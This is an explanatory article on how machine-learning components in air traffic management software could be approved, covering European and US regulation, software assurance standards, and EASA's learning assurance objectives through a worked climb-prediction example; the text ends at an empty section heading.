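# Certifying Machine Learning Components in Air Traffic Management Systems

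## How air traffic software is approved, and why learned components do not fit

Air traffic management (ATM) comprises the ground services and systems that keep aircraft separated and balance traffic with the capacity of airspace and airports. A service provider runs them in each area, such as NATS in the United Kingdom or the Air Traffic Organization of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. These providers depend on software, and until recently programmers wrote nearly all of it from written requirements. Some newer systems contain learned components, whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data by machine learning. A learned component can predict more accurately than the code it replaces and still be very hard to approve, because the approval standards assume that an engineer can trace everything a program does back to a requirement.

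### What the systems do

ATM works on three time scales. Flow planning happens hours or days ahead. When planners expect more flights than an airport or a stretch of airspace can handle, they hold some of those flights on the ground before departure. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that does this for Europe as its "Network Manager", handled an average of 35,133 flights a day in June 2026. Flow restrictions that month caused 3.09 million minutes of delay, according to EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report* (2026), or just under three minutes per flight. Learned components suit this work, which is largely forecasting. Cramet (2024), in *AI for the Aviation Network*, presents ISOBAR, a flow-planning tool with a learned predictor that uses weather, traffic demand and airspace data. Mas-Pujol and Delgado (2024), in *Prediction of ATFM impact for individual flights*, trained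 a model to predict how flow restrictions will affect particular flights. A bad forecast mostly causes delay, although a badly underestimated load can leave a controller with more traffic than one person can handle.

Controllers work minutes ahead to keep aircraft apart. In en-route airspace, they typically keep them 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A trajectory predictor estimates where each aircraft will be, and a conflict-detection tool compares the estimates and flags pairs that may come too close. Near the runway, controllers must decide how much distance to leave between two aircraft, allowing for the one in front slowing down first. EUROCONTROL's COAST service supplies airports with learned models for setting this distance, built from each airport's own weather and flight records. The resulting target distances appear on approach and tower controllers'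 displays, so a learned component already directly affects aircraft spacing.

Safety nets cover the last minute or two before a possible conflict. The best-known ground-based one, short-term conflict alert, extrapolates radar tracks and sounds an alarm when two aircraft are about to lose separation. Aircraft also carry their own collision-avoidance equipment. Safety nets still use conventional code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) chose two ATM examples for Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning: climb and descent prediction, and approach spacing. EASA gives no example of a learned safety net.

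### A climb rate that is wrong by a fifth

Climb prediction shows the difficulty. How fast an aircraft climbs depends on its weight, the weather and the airline's operating habits, but ground systems usually lack the actual weight. A conventional predictor looks up a typical rate for the aircraft type in a table. A learned predictor is trained on many thousands of recorded climbs and can pick up patterns that the table leaves out.

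EUROCONTROL has explored this in *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021), which contains draft safety documentation for a model from the Network Manager's laboratory. The model predicts climb and descent rates to improve trajectory calculation. Better trajectories also help conflict detection. *SESAR Solution 53B Contextual Note for V3* (2023), from the European air traffic research partnership SESAR Joint Undertaking, covers conflict-detection tools that perform better because the trajectories they use are less uncertain.

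Suppose a conflict-detection tool takes its climb rates from a trained neural network. (The figures here are invented, but ordinary.) A departing aircraft is passing 20,000 feet, cleared to climb to 34,000. Another aircraft is cruising at 30,000 feet, and their paths will cross in five minutes. The network predicts a climb of 2,500 feet per minute, which would put the departing aircraft at 32,500 feet at the crossing point, 2,500 feet above the other, so the tool shows no conflict. But the departing aircraft is heavy and the air is unusually warm, so it climbs at only 2,000 feet per minute. It reaches the crossing point at 30,000 feet, the same level as the other aircraft.

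The outcome then depends on the controller and the other safeguards. The controller may notice on the radar display that the climb is slow and stop it at 29,000 feet, but one who has come to rely on the tool may not. Short-term conflict alert should then sound, because it uses radar tracks, not the network's prediction. If that fails too, the collision-avoidance equipment on board should tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. All of these defences must fail for a collision to occur, but far fewer failures can cause a loss of separation, which is a reportable safety incident. The opposite error is milder, because the tool flags a conflict that would never have occurred and the controller levels off a climbing aircraft unnecessarily. If that happens every day, though, controllers start to discount the tool's alerts, including the correct ones.

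The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which the developer intends a learned component to work. For the climb model, it might list aircraft types and set limits on altitude and air temperature. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) illustrates the idea with an aircraft's flight envelope, the combinations of speed and altitude at which it can fly safely. An input is out of distribution (OOD) when it differs from the inputs represented in the data that engineers used to train and test the component. The ODD can differ from the range of conditions that the data cover. For example, a heavy aircraft climbing on a hot day can be within every limit of the ODD even though the training data may contain almost no climbs that combine that weight with that temperature.

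Generalisation means how well performance measured on known data carries over to new data from the same source. A climb model that generalises well will do about as well on next month's ordinary traffic as it did on last month's. This does not guarantee accuracy for an airliner that enters service next year, because its climbs do not come from the same source. A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks the component during operation and raises an alert, or triggers a fallback, when some condition no longer holds. A monitor for the climb model could compare each prediction with the climb rate that radar measures and switch back to the old table when the two diverge. In some designs, a safety net does part of this job.

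### Who approves what

Aircraft approval centres on the design. A manufacturer applies for a type certificate, the authority examines the design against published specifications, and the approval covers every aircraft of that type. Ground systems have never fitted this pattern well, because a control centre's software works with local airspace data and procedures and a particular staff, so the same product can be safe in one centre and unsafe in another. Approval under European law has therefore applied mainly to the changes a service provider makes.

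Regulation (EU) 2017/373 governs such changes to a provider's "functional system", which European law defines as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment, including hardware and software. A provider that wants to give its controllers the new climb predictor has to notify its national authority. It also has to identify the hazards, set safety criteria, analyse the risks and document an argument that the change will meet the criteria and continue to meet them. The authority decides, according to the risk, whether to review that argument. If it does, the provider may not put the change into service until the authority has approved it. Providers of other services, which do not control traffic themselves, have a narrower duty. They have to argue that their service will behave as specified in a specified context, and whoever uses the service assesses its effect on traffic. That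 is why Krastev's document for the Network Manager is titled "safety support case".

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768* (2023) added a layer of rules for the equipment itself. The Commission reasoned that air traffic control carries the greatest safety risk because controllers issue the instructions that keep aircraft apart, so the equipment that supports those instructions should face the strictest scrutiny. Equipment now falls into three classes.

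| Document | Equipment | Who issues it | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Controller–pilot communications; air traffic control equipment that enables separation or collision prevention | EASA | EASA |
| Declaration of design compliance | Ground-to-ground communications, navigation and surveillance | An approved design or production organisation | EASA |
| Statement of compliance | Other supporting equipment, including tools for flow and airspace management, aeronautical information and weather | The service provider, or an approved organisation at its request | The provider's national authority |

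EASA's *ATM/ANS Equipment Attestation* explains that a maker seeking a certificate must hold an organisation approval and submit a certification programme. EASA then investigates the maker's evidence of compliance before issuing the certificate. Even when the equipment is certified, the service provider must still assess the change when it installs the equipment among its own procedures and people.

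These classes depend on what the equipment is used for, regardless of whether it was trained. On a plain reading, the same climb model would need an EASA certificate as part of a controller's conflict-detection tool, but only a statement of compliance as part of a flow-planning tool. This is sensible because a wrong climb rate has very different consequences in the two tools.

The strict regime is also not yet fully in force. Until 12 September 2028, a provider may put even separation equipment into operation on its own statement of compliance. From the next day, that equipment will count as certified unless EASA finds that it falls short of the required level of safety, and EASA has until September 2030 to complete the evaluation. Makers need their organisation approval by September 2028, and EASA can issue an equipment certificate only after granting it. A learned conflict-detection tool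 could therefore enter service in Europe today without an EASA certificate, although the provider's change assessment would still apply in full.

In the United States, by contrast, the FAA both runs the air traffic service and oversees it. Its Air Traffic Organization acquires and operates the systems, and a separate office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, supervises that organization. New software goes through the FAA's own safety risk management process, which usually ends in an internal decision to accept the software, with no certificate for the manufacturer. American law still uses the term "certification", however. In 2018 Congress directed the FAA to plan research on "the certification of new technologies into the National Airspace System", and the agency responded with its *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*.

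"Certifying" has a strict and a loose sense. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, quote the strict definition from EU law, under which an authority issues a certificate to recognise, based on an appropriate assessment, that something complies with the applicable requirements. For ATM equipment in Europe, that covers only the top row of the table. Engineers and regulators commonly use the word for the whole process of showing that a ground system is safe enough to use, whatever document results. The loose sense is the useful one for learned components, because most of those now in development would never need a certificate in the strict sense.

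### From requirement to code to test

None of these laws specifies how to show that software works, so the industry relies on standards. DO-178C covers airborne software. A closely related standard covers ground software and is published as DO-278A by RTCA, an American standards body, and as ED-109A by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The two texts are identical. The FAA considers these standards its primary method of ensuring rigour in software design. European providers also use ED-153, a EUROCAE guideline for software in air navigation services.

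All of them grade software by assurance level, which sets how much development and verification evidence the software needs according to how severe the effects of its failure could be. *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation*, from the American aerospace trade association AIA, describes the airborne and ground schemes as similar processes. DO-178C has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. ED-109A/DO-278A has six, from AL1 down to AL6, of which AL4 has no airborne equivalent. ED-153 has four, and it states explicitly that the level depends on both how bad the worst effect is and how likely a software failure is to produce it.

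At worst, a wrong climb rate from the climb model could lead to a collision, but a controller or an independent alert could still prevent it. A provider could therefore argue for a middle assurance level. That argument depends on how well those other defences work. If controllers stop checking climbs themselves because the tool is usually right, the case for the lower level weakens even though the software has not changed.

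Once the level is set, the evidence forms a chain from system requirements to code. For the conventional climb predictor, the chain might begin with a system requirement that the tool flag any two aircraft due to pass within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other in the next eight minutes. Engineers break this into software requirements, one of which is that the predictor take the climb rate from the table for the aircraft type and correct it for air temperature. A programmer writes code to do this. A reviewer can trace the lines that make the correction back to the requirement, or start from the requirement and find the lines.

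Testers then derive test cases from the requirement. For example, the requirement determines the correct output for a given aircraft type at 20,000 feet in air ten degrees warmer than standard, and testers check whether the code returns it. At the stricter levels, they also measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code their tests ran. If no test reached a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

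The chain provides good evidence because ordinary code is regular. If one formula handles every temperature in a band, tests at the middle and each edge reveal a lot about the whole band, because the reviewer can see that the code has no special cases in between.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

In 2021 a joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE International, the American engineering standards body, published a gap analysis of these standards. EUROCAE numbers it ER-022, SAE numbers it AIR6988, and people in the field call it the Statement of Concerns. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* says the group was to review the standards for airborne and ground-based systems and assess whether they are compatible with a typical machine learning development. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, in Aviation Week,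 reports that the group found the standards inadequate for safety-critical uses and concluded that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance. The problem arises at every link of the chain, as the climb model illustrates.

The mismatch starts with the requirements. Engineers can require a network's predicted climb rate to fall within, say, 200 feet per minute of the true rate in 95 percent of climbs, but they cannot write down how the rate should depend on the inputs. If they could, they would not need a network. The network learns that relationship from recorded climbs, so the data set becomes part of the specification, and engineers cannot then use the specification to show that the data are wrong. If the records contain no heavy aircraft in hot weather, a network that mishandles heavy aircraft in hot weather still meets its specification. Engineers can address this by setting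 independent requirements for the data, such as a list of conditions the records must cover. But the FAA observes that traditional assurance practices contain no considerations for training and testing data sets.

Neural networks also lack meaningful traceability. A network computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and training adjusts the constants in them, called weights, until the outputs match the recorded climbs. The program that does the arithmetic is short and conventional. A reviewer can trace every line of it to a requirement, but this is nearly worthless because the same program would run equally well with weights that produced nonsense. The network predicts 2,500 feet per minute because of its weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement about temperature or anything else.

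Structural coverage fails for neural networks, and the failure is easy to miss because the coverage figures are high. Every input passes through nearly the whole network, so a handful of tests can run all of the code while showing almost nothing about how the network behaves on hot days.

Testers can still check a network in part against expected answers, because the recorded climbs supply true rates and some climbs can be kept out of training. But they cannot assume that a correct prediction for one input means correct predictions for similar inputs. Monzon Diaz notes in *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation* that a model may give significantly different outputs for small variations in its inputs. Correct predictions at ten and fifteen degrees above standard temperature therefore do not guarantee a correct one at twelve. Much denser testing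 soon becomes impractical, because type, weight, altitude, wind, temperature and operator can combine in too many ways. The FAA likewise criticises current practice for requiring comprehensive testing of typical input ranges, which are difficult even to define for many learned components.

The FAA also objects that many learned components do not give the repeatable, deterministic results that assurance practice requires. This is true of components that keep learning in service. But Monzon Diaz points out that a model, once implemented, gives the same output for the same input, like any other algorithm. The climb model would be of this kind because its weights would be frozen before installation, and the SAE and EUROCAE group has confined its work on a new standard to such offline learning. It is still hard to predict what a frozen model will output for an input that nobody has tried.

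Learned components are also harder to maintain. When a programmer corrects the temperature formula in the conventional predictor, the trace links show which tests to run again. Retraining the network with extra hot-weather climbs may change every weight, and can worsen its predictions for climbs it used to predict well. Cramet lists retraining at each airport as a remaining constraint for COAST. Since a provider's duty under Regulation 2017/373 applies to changes, every new set of weights raises the question of how much of the safety argument must be redone.

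Lanzi and colleagues identify a further problem in the safety assessment that sets the assurance level. Methods such as fault trees grew out of work on physical components, which break at rates that engineers can measure. These methods work poorly for human performance and for interactions that unfold over time. In the climb example, an analyst looking for failed components would find none, because the network computes exactly what its weights specify, the tool compares the trajectories correctly, and the display shows the result.

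These difficulties are less of a legal barrier than one might expect. Regulation 2017/373 requires a valid argument but does not require it to follow ED-109A, and ED-109A itself permits alternative methods if the applicant can justify them. A service provider may therefore argue on other grounds that its climb model is safe. But it can no longer use the ready-made argument that its authority already knows how to judge, and that loss matters a good deal in such a cautious field.

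The gap remained in 2024, when the FAA (2024) said that its traditional software assurance processes would require modification for AI. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, also finds the existing standards insufficient and gives the same reason, the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. The SAE and EUROCAE group has been writing a successor, ED-324/ARP6983. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from the open-source safety project ELISA, listed it in June as due at the end of 2026. EASA has meanwhile proposed to replace the broken links with what it calls learning assurance, which consists of planned, documented activities to show that a component's data, training and testing are adequate for its intended use.

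## EASA's approach: assure how the component was learned

EASA bases its case for learning assurance on how authorities already treat conventional software. Analysts can estimate the probability that a power supply will fail, but they do not estimate one for software errors, as EASA notes in Issue 02 of its concept paper. Instead, they accept that a recognised development process has made a serious remaining error unlikely enough. By the same reasoning, a developer who controls and documents the data, training and testing well enough should be able to earn comparable confidence in a learned component. EASA's standard is that a system with a learned component should carry no more risk than an equivalent traditional one.

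Under EASA's definition, learning assurance must give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough, and be robust, meaning it still behaves acceptably in adverse conditions.

The comparison with conventional software is inexact because nobody can trace a network's predictions to requirements. EASA uses the ODD, the operating conditions the developer declares, as a partial substitute. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft, reports that EASA calls these conditions a "proxy" for traceability. If a network predicts a climb rate of 2,500 feet per minute, an engineer can check whether the developer declared and tested those conditions, even though no one can say which rule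 produced the number.

### From the first roadmap to Issue 03

EASA set up an internal AI task force in October 2018 and published its first roadmap in February 2020, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). Also in 2020, it published a joint study of neural networks with Daedalean, a company whose visual landing guidance system later became a worked example in the concept paper. The concept paper draws on that study for its treatment of generalisation, stable training and OOD inputs, and for the finding that the mathematical guarantees then available for large networks were often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data.

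The first concept paper followed in December 2021, after what EASA describes as a year and a half of work and ten weeks of public consultation. It covered only systems that assist a person. By May 2023 EASA was applying its first two papers, the second still a draft, to certification projects through special conditions. These are requirements that an authority writes for one project when the general rules do not fit. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, dates Issue 02 to March 2024 and Proposed Issue 03 to 3 June 2026.

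None of these papers is law. Each sets numbered objectives for the applicant, the organisation seeking approval. For some objectives, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", an example of evidence it would probably accept. Issue 02 has been the most influential version because EASA chose it as the basis for the formal rules it began to propose in 2025.

### Six levels of authority

EASA classifies a system by how much it decides and acts for its human user. Issue 02 sets out six levels but gives guidance only for the lower four. The ATM examples in this table are illustrations.

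| Level | What the system does | The human's authority | ATM example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports gathering or analysing information | Full | A climb predictor feeds the conflict warnings on a controller's display |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | A tool lists several ways to resolve a conflict; the controller picks one and instructs the crew |
| 2A | Acts automatically, under the human's direction | Full | The controller picks a resolution and the tool sends it to the aircraft |
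| 2B | Takes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial | The controller and the tool divide a sector's traffic between them, and redivide it as traffic changes |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human who can override it when alerted | Limited | The tool separates all traffic in a quiet sector and alerts a remote supervisor when it has no safe solution |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no human involved | None | The same tool works without a supervisor |

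The climb model belongs at Level 1A, where EASA places predictions that add to what a person perceives. If the manufacturer later lets the tool recommend an altitude at which to stop the climb, the system moves to Level 1B. The level reflects the most that the system can do, so it does not change from hour to hour as automation modes do. An applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. EASA now also describes a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information with no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision.

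EASA uses the AI level and the assurance level together to decide which objectives apply, because the AI level does not measure danger. A Level 1A climb predictor can contribute to a collision, while a Level 2A tool that automatically files routine messages may do little harm when it fails.

### Four building blocks and a ceiling

The objectives fall into four groups, which EASA calls building blocks. The first, trustworthiness analysis, applies in full to every system. The applicant describes the system and its users, classifies the system, and assesses safety, information security and ethics. Machine learning adds a new security risk, because someone who tampers with the training data can change how the model behaves without touching any code.

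AI assurance covers learning assurance, data recording, and the explanations that developers and accident investigators need. Human factors covers what the controller needs to see and how the controller and the system share the work. The last block, safety risk mitigation, exists because EASA accepts that an applicant may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective in the previous two blocks. The applicant may then have to limit the remaining risk by other means, but these cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

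The depth of work in the last three blocks varies with the AI level and the assurance level. For example, EASA expects strict independence between training and test data for a component with a high assurance level, but it might tolerate some overlap for a low-criticality component.

Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept no learned component that contains software at the two most demanding levels of ED-153 or the three most demanding levels of ED-109A. Its reasons are that aviation has too little operating experience with the guidance and that nobody has yet worked out how to comply with some of the harder objectives. On the ED-109A scale, the limit is stricter for ground systems than for aircraft, because EASA excludes AL3 but will accept the corresponding airborne level, C.

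If the authority rejects the provider's argument for a middle assurance level and assigns the climb predictor the second-highest ED-153 level, EASA will not accept the component, even with more testing. The applicant also may not lower the assurance level of individual items inside the learned component, although engineers can sometimes justify this in conventional design when another part guards against the item's failure.

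The ceiling also limits EASA's central claim that learning assurance gives confidence comparable to that of conventional methods. EASA currently treats the two as comparable only for software whose failure other defences would probably contain. If they were comparable at every level, EASA would have no reason to exclude the levels at which confidence matters most.

### Requirements and the operational design domain

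Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from system requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of small units to tests of the whole system. EASA adds a second V, making a W. In the first half, developers go from requirements through data and training to a verified model. In the second, they turn that model into operational software and verify it again on the computer that will run it. Conventional parts of the system follow the ordinary V in parallel. EASA expects developers to go back and forth between steps many times.

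The applicant begins with a plan for the whole process (Objective DA-01) and then writes requirements for what EASA calls the AI/ML constituent, which is the model plus the conventional code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. For climb prediction, it might consist of the network, a routine that assembles flight-plan, radar and weather data, and a check that rejects climb rates no aircraft of that type could achieve. Objective DA-02 covers safety, security, function and interfaces. It also covers monitoring of the ODD, detection of OOD inputs and recording of data, so the developer has to plan for monitoring before training the model.

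Under Objective DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the ODD. EASA distinguishes the ODD, which applies to the learned component, from the operational domain of the surrounding system. For example, the conflict-detection tool might have to handle every aircraft that enters a centre's airspace, while the climb model's ODD could leave out helicopters and military jets. The tool would then need another source of climb rates for those aircraft, such as the old table. The ODD can also add parameters that matter only to the model, such as the age of the latest weather forecast. Occasionally the ODD is wider than the operational domain, because examples from just beyond a limit can help a model perform well near it.

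EASA lets the range of one parameter depend on another, because separate limits for each parameter would not catch the combination of a heavy aircraft and a hot day. The applicant could accept air up to 20 degrees warmer than standard for lightly loaded aircraft but only 10 degrees warmer for heavy ones. Without the actual weight, the developer would have to use a stand-in, such as the distance to the destination, since aircraft on long flights carry more fuel. A short-haul flight carrying a lot of fuel would then be wrongly treated as light.

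People with operational knowledge have to review the result. Under Objective DA-07, specialists in the surrounding system and in the learned component check that the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies are correct and complete. This review is important because every later claim of coverage refers to this list. If the list omits an airline's habit of climbing slowly to save fuel, a developer can cover the whole ODD and still have no evidence of how the component handles those climbs.

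### Data management

Before collecting data, the applicant writes data quality requirements (Objective DA-04). They cover accuracy, resolution, origin, protection against corruption, completeness, representativeness, and the independence of the data sets from one another. The developer then collects data to match the ODD (Objective DM-01) and checks the labels, which are the right answers the model learns to reproduce (Objective DM-02). For climb prediction, the labels come from radar records of how fast each aircraft climbed, whereas people may have to label every picture by hand for an image classifier.

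Cleaning the data (Objectives DM-03 and DM-04) can do real damage, even though it looks routine. In one of EASA's examples, radar plots are missing, and a developer can delete the incomplete record or fill the gap, often with an average value. Filling gaps with averages makes unusual climbs look ordinary. Removing outliers is worse in this case, because a very slow climb may be a recording error or a heavy aircraft in hot air, and a developer who deletes all the slowest climbs also deletes the dangerous ones. EASA lists the removal of "presupposed outliers" among the sources of error that the applicant must look for.

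Objective DM-07 requires verification of the data against the quality requirements throughout this work. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the records in each. If the climb model has six parameters (aircraft type, altitude, temperature, wind, operator and distance to destination) and the developer divides each into ten bands, there are a million boxes. Many will be empty because some operators do not fly some types and some types never reach certain altitudes. Others will be empty because the flights are rare. No formula can distinguish boxes that should be empty from boxes that are missing rare flights, and EASA accepts that assessing completeness needs extensive expert judgement in most cases.

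Representativeness is a separate property, which requires the records to have the same distribution as real traffic. For simple quantities such as altitude, standard statistical tests can compare the two. The two requirements conflict. To fill the hot-weather boxes, a developer may add every available hot-weather climb or generate synthetic ones, and the training data will then contain a much higher proportion of them than real traffic does. One sensible answer is to add these cases to the training data but keep the test data representative. The test data then contain few hot-weather climbs, so the developer needs an extra test set of hard cases and has to report its results separately.

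The applicant divides the data into three sets under Objective DM-06. Developers train the model on the training set, compare versions on the validation set, and reserve the test set for the final measurement. For safety-related uses, EASA says that the test set should share no data point with the other two. Read literally, this rule is too weak for trajectories. Two radar measurements of one aircraft taken ten seconds apart are different data points, but if a model was trained on the first, predicting the second is little evidence that it works well. A careful developer would put all the data from a flight, and preferably from a whole day, in the same set, because aircraft that depart on the same afternoon climb through the same weather.

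Records also have to be traceable from the final data set to their source, and every operation on them has to be reproducible. This restores some of the lost traceability, because reviewers can trace a missing group of climbs to the filter that removed it.

### Training and generalisation

The developer documents the type of model, the training algorithm, the measures of success and the acceptable limits before training starts (Objectives LM-01 and LM-02). EASA excludes components that keep learning in service, so the weights must be fixed at approval. Objective LM-07 requires the applicant to justify the model's complexity, because a model that is too simple will miss real patterns in how aircraft climb, and one that is too complex will memorise chance features of the flights in its training data. The applicant must also show that training is reproducible.

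Objective LM-04 is short: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." A bound limits the difference between the error that developers measured on known data, E_in, and the error to expect in operation, E_out. It takes the form

$$P\big(|E_{out} - E_{in}| < \varepsilon\big) > 1 - \delta$$

where ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails because the data set was an unlucky sample. Suppose the climb model's average error on its training data is 150 feet per minute, ε is 30 and δ is 0.01. With 99 percent confidence, the average error in operation will then stay below 180. The applicant can carry the extra 30 into the safety assessment as a margin.

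The guarantee holds only if operational flights come from the same source as the data. EASA also cautions that the guarantee covers only the average over all flights. The average error could be 180 feet per minute even if the error were 500 feet per minute on every hot-weather departure, provided there were few such departures. Whether anyone can obtain a useful bound for a realistic network is a statistical question and part of the wider dispute about testing and proof.

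### Verifying the trained model

Developers then measure performance on the test set (Objective LM-09) and send the result back to the safety assessment (Objective SA-01). This step determines whether the method produces safety evidence or only accuracy figures, so an example with invented numbers follows.

The safety team first defines the dangerous failure, for instance that the model overstates the climb rate by 400 feet per minute or more. An ordinary accuracy score would be the wrong measure because it treats this error the same as understating the climb rate, which is mainly a nuisance. In a test set of 40,000 climbs, the model makes the dangerous error 120 times (0.3 percent). The team adds a margin to this rate for generalisation beyond the test set. It then works out how much the conventional code around the model reduces the risk, perhaps by discarding predictions that disagree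 with the climb rate on radar.

EASA next asks where the large errors occur. Suppose that 90 of the 120 involve long-haul departures in hot weather, and that the test set contains only 900 such climbs. The failure rate for that group is 10 percent, more than thirty times the overall rate. The applicant might narrow the ODD to exclude those flights, go back to using the table for them, or make the conflict-detection tool allow for a wider range of possible climbs. Without this step, the applicant would have put the 0.3 percent in the safety case without knowing that the rate was much higher for these flights.

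EASA also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as too few hot-weather climbs in the training data, and more data of the right kind reduces it. Aleatory uncertainty is scatter in the data themselves. Two flights can have identical data in the ground system but climb differently because one is ten tonnes heavier, and more records will not remove that difference while the weight is unknown. Learning assurance addresses epistemic uncertainty, but the applicant has to handle aleatory uncertainty in the design of the whole system, for example by giving the conflict-detection tool a range of possible altitudes instead of a single predicted altitude.

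Several objectives concern how the model responds to disturbance. Under Objective LM-11, developers check whether small changes to the training data or a different random starting point produce a noticeably different model. Under Objective LM-12, they check across the whole ODD whether slight variations in the inputs, such as sensor noise, change the output disproportionately. Objective LM-13 calls for "verification of the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions". The tests should include extreme combinations within the ODD, OOD inputs, and adversarial cases built to make the model fail.

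Testing at intervals can still miss a region between two test points where the component performs badly. Formal methods, which prove a property mathematically for a whole range of inputs, could close some of those gaps. EASA calls them promising but judges that, in the current state of research, they work only locally. For example, a proof might show that no small change in temperature or wind greatly changes the prediction for one particular climb, but it would not cover other climbs.

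If the model fails its test, developers return to an earlier step. Suppose they find the hot-weather problem in the test results, add hot-weather climbs to the training data and retrain. They have now used the test set to improve the model, so that set no longer provides an independent measurement. EASA warns that such a repeat may require a new test set, which for this fault could mean waiting for another summer.

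### Implementation and verification on the target system

The second half of the W is more familiar. Developers convert the trained model into a form that the operational computer can run. Under Objective IMP-04, they identify every conversion and check whether it affects behaviour. Removing the parts used only in training should change nothing, but storing the weights with fewer digits may change predictions slightly. If it does, the developer must return to the learning stage and verify the altered model. The surrounding program then goes through ordinary software assurance under Objective IMP-05.

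Hardware is harder to assure if the system uses graphics processors, which most developers use to train networks. EASA says that existing guidance does not account for some of their features, such as timing that varies from one run to the next. This should be less of a problem for the climb model than for a camera system on an aircraft, because the climb model's network can be small and a control centre can run it on conventional processors.

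Verification then starts again with the installed version. Developers check that the conversion has preserved the model's properties (Objective IMP-06), repeat the performance measurement with the test set (IMP-08), and repeat the stability and robustness tests (IMP-09 and IMP-10). Objective IMP-11 adds tests against the requirements, both on the target computer and inside the subsystem with realistic connections to everything around it. Testing inside the subsystem can expose faults unrelated to learning. For example, a good model will give absurd climb rates if it was trained on temperatures in degrees Celsius but the operational weather feed supplies kelvin.

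### Checking the checks

EASA calls the last learning step "verification of verification". Under Objective DM-08, after the model has passed its tests, the applicant confirms that the ODD and the data sets were appropriate. Under Objectives LM-16 and IMP-12, the applicant does the same for the tests of the trained model and of the finished component. Objective QA-01 separately requires quality assurance, with the degree of independence set by the assurance level.

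This step contains EASA's closest substitute for structural coverage. The applicant should evaluate performance for all pairs of ODD parameters. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and if each parameter is divided into ten bands, there are 1,500 combinations to examine, compared with a million for all six parameters together. A heavy aircraft on a hot day is one of those 1,500, provided that the ODD includes distance to destination as the stand-in for weight, so a diligent applicant should find the fault in the running example.

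Pairwise coverage could still miss a fault that needs three conditions. The model might handle heavy aircraft in hot weather well on average and fail only with a particular engine type. Pairwise coverage is justified in practice because a developer can achieve it. But conventional structural coverage identifies code that no test has reached and that still needs explaining, whereas pairwise coverage gives no such indication when a pair of conditions passes its test but may fail in combination with a third.

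### Monitoring and later changes

A learned component's performance can decline even if no one modifies it, because the traffic changes. Under Objective SA-02, the applicant identifies the data to record in service, and under SA-03 it defines measures, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that the design assumptions still hold. For the climb model, the provider might compare predicted and actual rates for each aircraft type every month and investigate any type whose average error exceeds 200 feet per minute. This check would soon detect the effect of a new engine variant. European service providers already have to specify monitoring criteria for any change to their systems.

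EASA also expects the system to detect inputs outside the ODD as they arrive, and to keep operating safely when they do. It considers detection relatively simple for a few numerical inputs and much harder for images. For the climb model, detection is relatively simple, at least for inputs outside the declared limits.

Operational records are harder to use for monitoring a tool when controllers act on its predictions. When the tool predicts a conflict, the controller often stops the climb, and nobody learns how fast the aircraft would have climbed. The records therefore contain fewer complete climbs in the situations where the prediction mattered. The provider can partly correct for this by measuring the first minute or two of each climb, before the controller intervenes.

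Under EASA's scheme, an approved tool may need approval again when it moves to another control centre, even one run by the same provider. If the model stays the same, the applicant can focus on the differences in the ODD and skip some objectives. If developers retrain an existing model for a new task or location (transfer learning), almost all of EASA's data, learning and implementation objectives apply, so the new weights reopen much of the safety argument. A provider that wants to retrain its climb model every season would have to automate much of the work of producing evidence, and EASA discusses automated pipelines for preparing data and for building and testing models.

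### Which objectives are still out of reach

In Issue 02, EASA writes that current technology may not yet be good enough to meet some of the objectives. Generalisation bounds are the clearest example. Theoretical bounds are loose, and an applicant can avoid them by deriving a bound from a large test set, but then needs that data in addition to the training data. EASA also asks applicants to convert performance measurements into failure probabilities where the safety assessment needs numbers, but acknowledges in a footnote that relating the two is challenging and needs more research.

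These gaps have affected what companies propose. The 2023 roadmap reports that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants away from learned models and back towards AI that reasons from explicit knowledge. EASA gives this as one of its main reasons for widening the roadmap.

Climb prediction is close to the best case for learning assurance. Each flight supplies a labelled example, the inputs are a short list of numbers, and an independent measurement of the actual climb is available within minutes. A developer should be able to meet the objectives on data traceability, independence and performance, and to build a test set large enough to support a useful bound on average error. But ordinary traffic cannot quickly supply evidence about rare combinations of inputs. Learning assurance would be harder from the start for a tool that recommends resolutions to conflicts, because a controller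 tries only one resolution and nobody observes what the others would have done.

### What the 2026 draft adds

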